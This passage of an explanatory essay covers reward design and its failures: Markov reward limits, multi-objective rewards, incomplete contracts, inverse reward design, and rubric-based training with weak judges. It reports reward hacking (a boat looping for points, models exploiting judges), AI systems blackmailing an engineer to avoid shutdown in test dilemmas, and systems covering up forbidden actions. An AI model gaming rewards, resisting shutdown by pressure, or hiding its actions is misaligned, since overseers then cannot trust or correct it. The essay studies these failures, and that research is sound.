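| Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | 0 | No |

Asking only at the start must beat asking twice, so $x > x + y$ and $y must be negative. But asking only at the end must beat never asking, so $y$ must be positive. No numbers satisfy both conditions. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it changes the size of $y$ but not its sign.

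A reward with memory solves the problem. The system receives 1 the first time it asks and loses 1 if it asks again, so both acceptable policies earn 1 and both unacceptable ones earn 0. The reward depends on only one fact about the past, whether the system has already asked. If the designer makes that fact part of the state, the reward is Markov again. A single reward can therefore express this goal, and whether a Markov reward can do so depends on how the designer describes the situation.

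Such tasks aren't rare curiosities. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of these sets but not all. (Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state a reward can favour any set of actions.)

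Memory also helps a reward represent risk aversion. Suppose each extra unit of some benefit is worth less than the one before, so that a total of $G$ is worth $\sqrt{G}$. The first unit is then worth 1 and the hundredth about 0.05, so the reward for a unit has to depend on the running total. Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward signal can represent risk-averse preferences. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce the standard kinds of risk aversion across all possible histories, at least with the usual discount rates. But if the state includes the running total, the reward can be the change in $\sqrt{G}$.

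The drawback of using memory is that the number of possible histories soon grows too large for an agent to learn a separate value for each. If ten different things can happen at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories after 20 steps. In practice, a designer has to pick out the few facts about the past that matter. This was easy for the caller's name, but a reward for new mathematics would have to take account of everything mathematicians already know, and nobody has a short list of the parts that matter.

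Not knowing enough about the environment can also be an obstacle. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists, but it requires a complete description of how the environment responds to each action. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

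Skalse and Abate give the example of telling a robot to always remain *able* to return to where it started. If the designer knows the building's layout, they can list the places the robot couldn't return from and penalize entering them. Such a list also exists for an unfamiliar building, but the designer can't write it. People usually want a robot to learn its way around, so a reward that requires a full map in advance is of limited use.

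### One reward or several

Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent should receive several rewards and keep them separate. Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose only speed and safety matter, each scored from 0 to 10. A reckless taxi scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, one that barely moves scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a sensible one scores 4 for both. If speed has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is at least 5 whatever the weights, so the sensible taxi never has the highest total.

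Skalse and Abate show that this is a general limit. A Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several Markov rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards would give the same ranking. Except in some trivial cases, this rules out giving one aim strict priority over another, judging a policy by its worst score, and maximizing one score once another has reached a threshold.

A single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If each trip earns the lower of its two scores, the sensible taxi gets 4 and the others get 0. This reward has to come at the end of the trip or depend on a record of the trip so far, but it is still a single reward. This approach works for a goal that applies to each trip, but not in general for a rule about averages over many trips, because such a rule can break independence, as the limit on the hospital's mistakes did.

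Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the value of food relative to water changes with the animal's condition. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but concedes that having many drives isn't enough to refute it. A formula can combine the drives into one number, and the state can include how hungry the animal is.

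Several rewards together can still express goals that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards picks out exactly that set. For the call handler, one reward could add a point each time the system asks for a name and another could subtract one. Requiring a total of at least 1 on the first and at least −1 on the second leaves only the policies that ask exactly once. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra expressive power always means giving up at least one of their conditions. Whether that is a problem depends on the condition. Giving up independence can lead to odd choices like the hospital's coin toss, but wanting to ask for a name only once is reasonable.

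The practical case for using several rewards seems stronger than the theoretical one. If a taxi company decides to give safety more weight, a system that has learned about speed and safety separately can adapt quickly, perhaps without retraining. After an accident, engineers can see which trade-off the system made. Vamplew and colleagues also imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety, human safety and production separately could detect that it has never had to trade them off like this, and shut down or ask a person.

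None of this helps when the designers leave something out. Separate rewards for speed, safety and energy still give a taxi no incentive to avoid blocking an ambulance. The theorem about omitted features also applies to a list of rewards, once the system combines them into a single aim.

### Contracts with gaps

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that, with one reward or several, people may be unable to design a reward that produces a squirrel's behaviour, even if one exists. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a similar problem that economists and lawyers have studied for decades. In theory, a contract could align an employer's and a worker's interests perfectly by specifying what the worker earns for every action in every possible situation, but nobody writes such contracts. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday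 for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

The reasons for gaps in contracts mostly carry over to rewards.

| Why a contract has a gap | Counterpart in a reward | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | An unforeseen side effect | Not known |
| Covering it would take too much work | Designers leave out rare cases | Too costly |
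| A court couldn't verify what happened | Nobody has a workable way to compute or teach the reward | Too hard to measure or implement |
| The parties expect to learn more and renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Not known yet |

OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The boat went in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. A reward for finishing would have been easy to express and measure, but the designers didn't foresee the need for it. By contrast, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that courteous driving is difficult to reward, while arriving quickly without speeding or crashing is fairly easy to reward. People still recognize courtesy when another driver lets them in.

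All of these gaps, and most of the losses in the earlier cases, could remain even if the designer's preferences met all of Bowling and colleagues' conditions. A reward could easily include survival after a heart attack or whether a maintainer would merge a change, but the scores omitted them because they are slow or expensive to observe. The expressivity results better explain losses in goals whose value depends on a long history or on comparisons that people can't make.

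Contracts with gaps usually work because people fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases will walk around it. She knows that her employer would object, that a court might make her pay, and that other people would think badly of her. These unwritten terms are effectively part of her contract.

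Adding a penalty for broken vases, or for disturbing anything at all, doesn't replace this knowledge. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, breaking the vase may be right, but if the vase is sacred to those people, breaking it may still be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot will need some way of consulting norms outside its reward. A current language model would probably give sensible advice about the vase if asked, so AI systems have more of this knowledge than they did in 2018. But training on a reward that counts only boxes could still produce a system that doesn't use this knowledge.

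TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes a proposal from a 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, in which an agent gradually adjusts its reward in response to the user's feedback, adding new measurements and dropping ones that no longer matter. Parties to a contract do something similar when they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. The proposal is compatible with Sutton's original hypothesis, which requires only that a suitable reward exist, not that anyone can write it down before the agent starts work.

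## Designing rewards that recover what a score omits

Designers who suspect that a reward leaves something out can reduce the damage by changing the reward, limiting how strongly a system optimizes for it, or bringing in information from outside it. The table matches the main remedies to the five decisions that turn a goal into a score.

| Decision | Remedies that mainly address it |
|---|---|
| Which part of the goal to work on | Add terms to the reward; hold unscored features steady |
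| Which inputs and outputs to allow | Score free-form answers against a written rubric |
| How to measure success | Stop one criterion from making up for another; audit some of the verdicts |
| Which cases to test | Treat the reward as evidence from the cases its designer considered; renew the tests |
| What to conclude from a high score | Stop training early; use independent assessors; teach reasons as well as verdicts |

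### Adding terms and constraints

The obvious remedy is to score more of the goal, but each added measure can also reward behavior that works against the goal. Suppose the hospital scores nurses on callers' satisfaction as well as the number of calls they close. A nurse can then raise her score by being kind and patient, but also by telling worried callers that nothing is wrong, whether or not that is true.

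A constraint is harder to trade away. The hospital could count a nurse's calls only if a doctor reviewing recordings approves at least 95% of her advice. She can't make up for bad advice by working faster, but she also gains nothing by improving from 95% to 99%. Gao and Coley had some success with a similar approach, multiplying drug-design scores by an estimate of how easy each molecule is to make.

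Designers should probably first add the most important things the score omits, because a simplified reward is safer when it leaves out only minor things. But they can add only what they have thought of and can measure, and leaving out even one thing can still do serious harm.

### Limiting how far the score rises

If designers can't list everything a score omits, they can restrict what the system does to raise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a robot that must leave every unscored attribute at its starting level. Under this constraint, any rise in the score is a real gain for the person if the score matches their values on the scored attributes.

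The earlier worker has ten units of effort to divide between a scored task $a$ and an unscored task $b$, with a true value of $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. If the worker must keep $b$ at 1, the true value can rise only to 4, when $a$ reaches 9. This rule prevents the later fall in true value, but it also keeps the worker from reaching the best possible value, 4.47.

The manager can do better by changing the score along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of slightly more of it, relative to the resources that this would use. At $a = 9$ and $b = 1$, the sensitivities are

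$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{9}} = \frac{1}{6} \quad \text{for } a, \qquad \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1}} = \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for } b.$$

So the manager should now score $b$. As the worker moves effort to $b$, the true value climbs to 4.47 when both tasks get five units. If the manager then leaves the new score in place, the worker keeps moving effort to $b$, and the true value drops back to 3.16 when $b$ has all ten units.

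Scoring the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement if the robot wastes no resources and stays close to the current state between checks. If the robot can waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of something unscored for a tiny gain in score, and the only safe choice is to turn it off at once. If the person updates the score often and the robot leaves unscored attributes alone, the person can eventually reach the best possible state by always scoring the most and least sensitive attributes.

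This requires the person to know how sensitive each attribute is, including hard-to-measure ones. The robot also has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it. Researchers have tried penalizing any change to the world, but, as in the vase example, some changes are justified. The person must also still be able to change the score or turn the robot off, which a capable robot might have a reason to prevent.

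Developers of language models usually rely on a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. A larger penalty doesn't necessarily separate good changes from bad ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports medical experiments in which the penalty restored answer quality only when it was so strong that the model stopped learning.

Developers can also stop training early, if they can tell when to stop. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a weaker language model as the judge. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it could not be used to detect the decline.

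Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate when in training a model's answers are best without using a stronger judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the grading criteria, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the criteria. As a model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four of their main runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges rated the model highest.

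Stopping training at the right moment saves the best model a run produces, but it doesn't improve the reward. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 with the weak judge, but it reached 0.316 with a stronger one and was still rising when training ended.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, and her reward works well on maps with those terrains. But the reward contains no penalty for lava, so when the robot meets lava, it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

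To work out what Alice might have meant, the robot needs a model of how she chose the reward. Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a route $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass and dirt it crosses, and let the reward be a weighted sum of those features. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$, but the weights that express what she really wants are $w^*$. Let $\tilde M$ be the map she had in mind, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes the robot would take there under $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

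$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that she would really like on the map she had in mind. The number $\beta$ represents how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about any candidate weights $w$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

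Here $P(w)$ is the probability the robot assigned to the weights $w$ before it saw her reward. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, which stops the calculation from favouring weights that make every route look good.

Alice's map has no lava, so every route crosses zero lava squares and the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. Every possible value of that weight therefore explains her choice equally well, and the robot can't learn anything about lava from her reward, though it does learn something about grass.

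The agent still has to decide what to do. Suppose each step lowers the reward by 1, a direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes ten steps.

| Possible reward for each lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −5 | −16 | −10 |

A robot that takes the reward literally uses the middle row and goes straight across. If it treats the three rows as equally likely and averages them, the direct route scores about −8.7, which is still better than the detour. It takes the detour only if it compares the routes by their worst cases. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their inference with cautious planning.

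In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava much less often than robots that followed their given reward literally. The method helped even when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. Results were worse when a program first labeled every square as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as the target.

The method also helped in a simple case of reward hacking. Two sensors always agreed on the training map, and Alice's reward happened to use one of them. On the new map, the sensors sometimes disagreed. The literal robot followed the sensor in the reward, while the robot using the method headed for a target that both sensors identified.

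The drawback of cautious planning is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to need to ask the designer questions. Their model also assumes that designers make fairly random mistakes, whereas real designers may all overlook the same thing. And the robot can't infer a true reward that it never considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates for the true reward can include ones the designer couldn't have written, but the robot still needs initial beliefs about them.

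A designer can also supply more evidence of the underlying goal by writing a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that infers one common goal from all of these rewards. An engineer could write one reward for a car in clear weather and another for snow, without having to write a formula that works in both. The paper reports that this was easier for designers and gave better results.

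Scaling any of this to language models looks hard. The calculation requires a record of the situations the designer had in mind and predictions of how the system would behave under many alternative rewards. A company that trains on millions of problems may have the record, but it can't retrain the model for every alternative.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as "tells the caller to seek emergency care". People or language models write the criteria for each question, and a judge, which in training is usually a language model, checks which of them an answer meets. If $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight, the usual reward is

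$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Rubrics let developers reward medical advice or essays, which have no answer key, and training with them often works. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training raised a small model's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. When two AI judges compared writing samples without seeing a rubric, they almost never preferred the untrained model's.

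In medicine, though, the same kind of training made the answers worse. Scores rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that practising doctors wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

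When a score is the sum of points for each criterion, an answer can make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria of equal weight: two about urgent care, three about care at home and three about follow-up. The last column gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

| Answer | Urgent care | Home care | Follow-up | Ordinary score | Grouped score |
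|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and clear | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Long and patchy | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6/8 | 3/8 |
| Nothing on urgent care | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6/8 | 6/8 |

Grouping puts the short answer ahead of the patchy one. It doesn't fix the third answer, because the groups still add up.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that groups criteria like this and adds a failure clause to each group. For example, an answer that delays urgent care gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains. With ProRubric, scores on the doctors' criteria ended at 36.8, compared with 26.0 under ordinary rubric training. The reply about the baby's fever shrank by half and met both criteria.

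That still recovers only 38% of the loss. Asking the judge for one verdict on the whole list, without any grouping, recovered nearly 40%. So adding up criteria explains part of the damage, but most of it remained under every way of combining them. These figures come from an AI judge applying the doctors' criteria, not from doctors' own verdicts on the answers.

The researchers could see the bad incentive before they trained anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and watched how the reward changed. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A developer can run this kind of test with few resources.

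### Undeserved credit and missing criteria

A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it or because it leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two causes by comparing the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the training judge's newly accepted criteria the whole panel rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

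- The judge accepted part of what a criterion required. If an answer had to give a dose and warn about side effects, the dose alone might pass.
- The judge filled in something the answer only implied, such as a reason for its advice.
- The judge accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the specific claim the criterion asked for.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that better judges make the same mistakes less often. A developer could reduce the most common type by splitting compound criteria, though this also creates more small items on which a model can earn points.

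The strong judge didn't solve the other problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

A likely cause is that criteria rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid.

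Other researchers try to find or repair these faults. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in a judge so they can see exactly when a model starts to exploit it. They also test whether an AI agent can spot that moment from the training logs. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

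Using people as judges wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the panel's members agreed with expert graders on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. People are also too slow to judge every answer in a training run, so developers need a way to use a limited number of careful judgments.

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

An audit checks an accepted answer by a slower and more reliable method than the verifier. Moya and colleagues showed that the training record can't reveal accepted errors, and also proved that the record isn't enough to correct them. If the right and wrong accepted answers swapped places, the record would stay the same, but an adjustment that made errors rarer before the swap would make correct answers rarer after it. So no method that uses only the record, including penalties for moving away from the starting model, can guarantee fewer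 accepted errors without losing correct answers.

Their correction uses the audited errors to adjust each training step. Let $g$ be the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest, and let $h$ be the direction that raises the rate of audited errors fastest. Pushing directly against $h$ might also make correct answers rarer, because the same parameters produce both. The correction therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ and pushes against the rest:

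$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

For example, a model with only two parameters might have $g = (1, 0)$ and $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. The part of $h$ not along $g$ is $(0, 0.8)$. Pushing against it lowers the error rate by $0.64\lambda$ per unit of training time without changing the acceptance rate. If the audits cover every kind of error, each accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so the rate of correct accepted answers must rise by the same amount. Ordinary training raises the error rate by 0.6 per unit of time, so the error rate falls overall only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 0.94.

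Moya and colleagues tried this on the digit-replacement task where ordinary training left 2.2% of answers correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them.

These are excellent results, but the task suited the method. A computer could audit each answer perfectly, and most wrong answers came from one shortcut, so a sample was bound to include many examples of it. A rare error may never appear in the audits, in which case the method can't correct for it. Mistaken audits would also weaken the correction.

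Expert audits can also take a lot of time. A training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* produces 153,600 answers. If a verifier accepted half of them and doctors audited a quarter of the accepted ones at ten minutes each, the doctors would need 3,200 hours. Developers would do better to audit where errors are likely, for example after a sudden rise in the reward, although such a sample is less useful for estimating the overall error rate.

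A company can also audit the verifier before training, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with pairs of explanations. The verifier that checked only the final decision picked the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The one that ignored unnecessary features picked it 20.8% of the time. A verifier with one important rule missing got about 10% of all the policy's decisions wrong but picked the worse explanation only 4.2% of the time, and training on an outdated policy did no clear harm. The rate at which a verifier misranked explanations was therefore a better warning than its rate of wrong decisions.

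### Renewing tests and keeping assessors independent

A fixed test gets easier to exploit the longer people or programs train on it. CASP's organizers deal with this by finding new proteins and changing the categories. In AI training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to vary the test that takes less work, which is to randomly leave out some of a rubric's criteria at every step. This makes it harder for a model to fit one exact list. But if the full rubric doesn't mention clarity, no random part of it will either, so somebody still has to look at the answers and write new criteria.

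An independent judge can show where a reward needs to change. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* grades the model's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then counts the criteria that the training judge accepts and the other rejects. A growing count suggests that the model is learning to please the training judge in particular.

Using a second judge from a different family matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the training judge also scored the medical answers as worse after training, but it showed a smaller decline. Before training, on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria, it passed answers that an unrelated judge failed, and after training this rose to nearly half.

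But independent judges don't always agree. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of cases and the other preferred it in 90.3%. Averaging these figures would hide the disagreement. Someone who knows the science has to read the answers to find out what each judge is responding to.

An outside assessor also becomes less independent when developers act on its scores. If a company adds those scores to the reward, the model will start to exploit the assessor's mistakes too. Using the scores only to choose the best of ten finished models exploits those mistakes much less than thousands of training steps would, but some of the winner's lead will still be luck. Assessors need to keep some tests that nobody uses to train or choose models.

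### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

Developers can also try to teach a model why some actions are better, in the hope that it will act well in situations no test covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

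Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI had behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The next set of responses covered the same kind of dilemma, but the AI was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

But training on cases so close to the test improved the model's test result without improving its results in separate automated audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

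In a quite different set of training examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on these examples matched the best result on the dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the audits. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

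These comparisons don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The instructions that produced more explanation may have improved the responses in other ways. For the advice examples, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and skipping that step raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%. Careful examples clearly helped, but it is less certain that the explanations were the reason.

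OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its reasoning training. The effects tended to disappear after the reasoning training. Which kind of document the model had seen made little difference on realistic conversations and agent tasks. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the improvement did survive later reinforcement learning, so the outcome may depend on the documents, the model or the training that follows.

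In Anthropic's later *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since some training can generalize much better than the rest and still fall short. By then, Claude and other AI systems had also misbehaved outside fictional tests, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

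Stated reasons can become a proxy too, because a model rewarded for good explanations may learn to write them without using them to decide what to do. The explanations in Kutasov and colleagues' data were the ones the model gave to users, not its private reasoning. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity, so they don't have to rely on what it writes.
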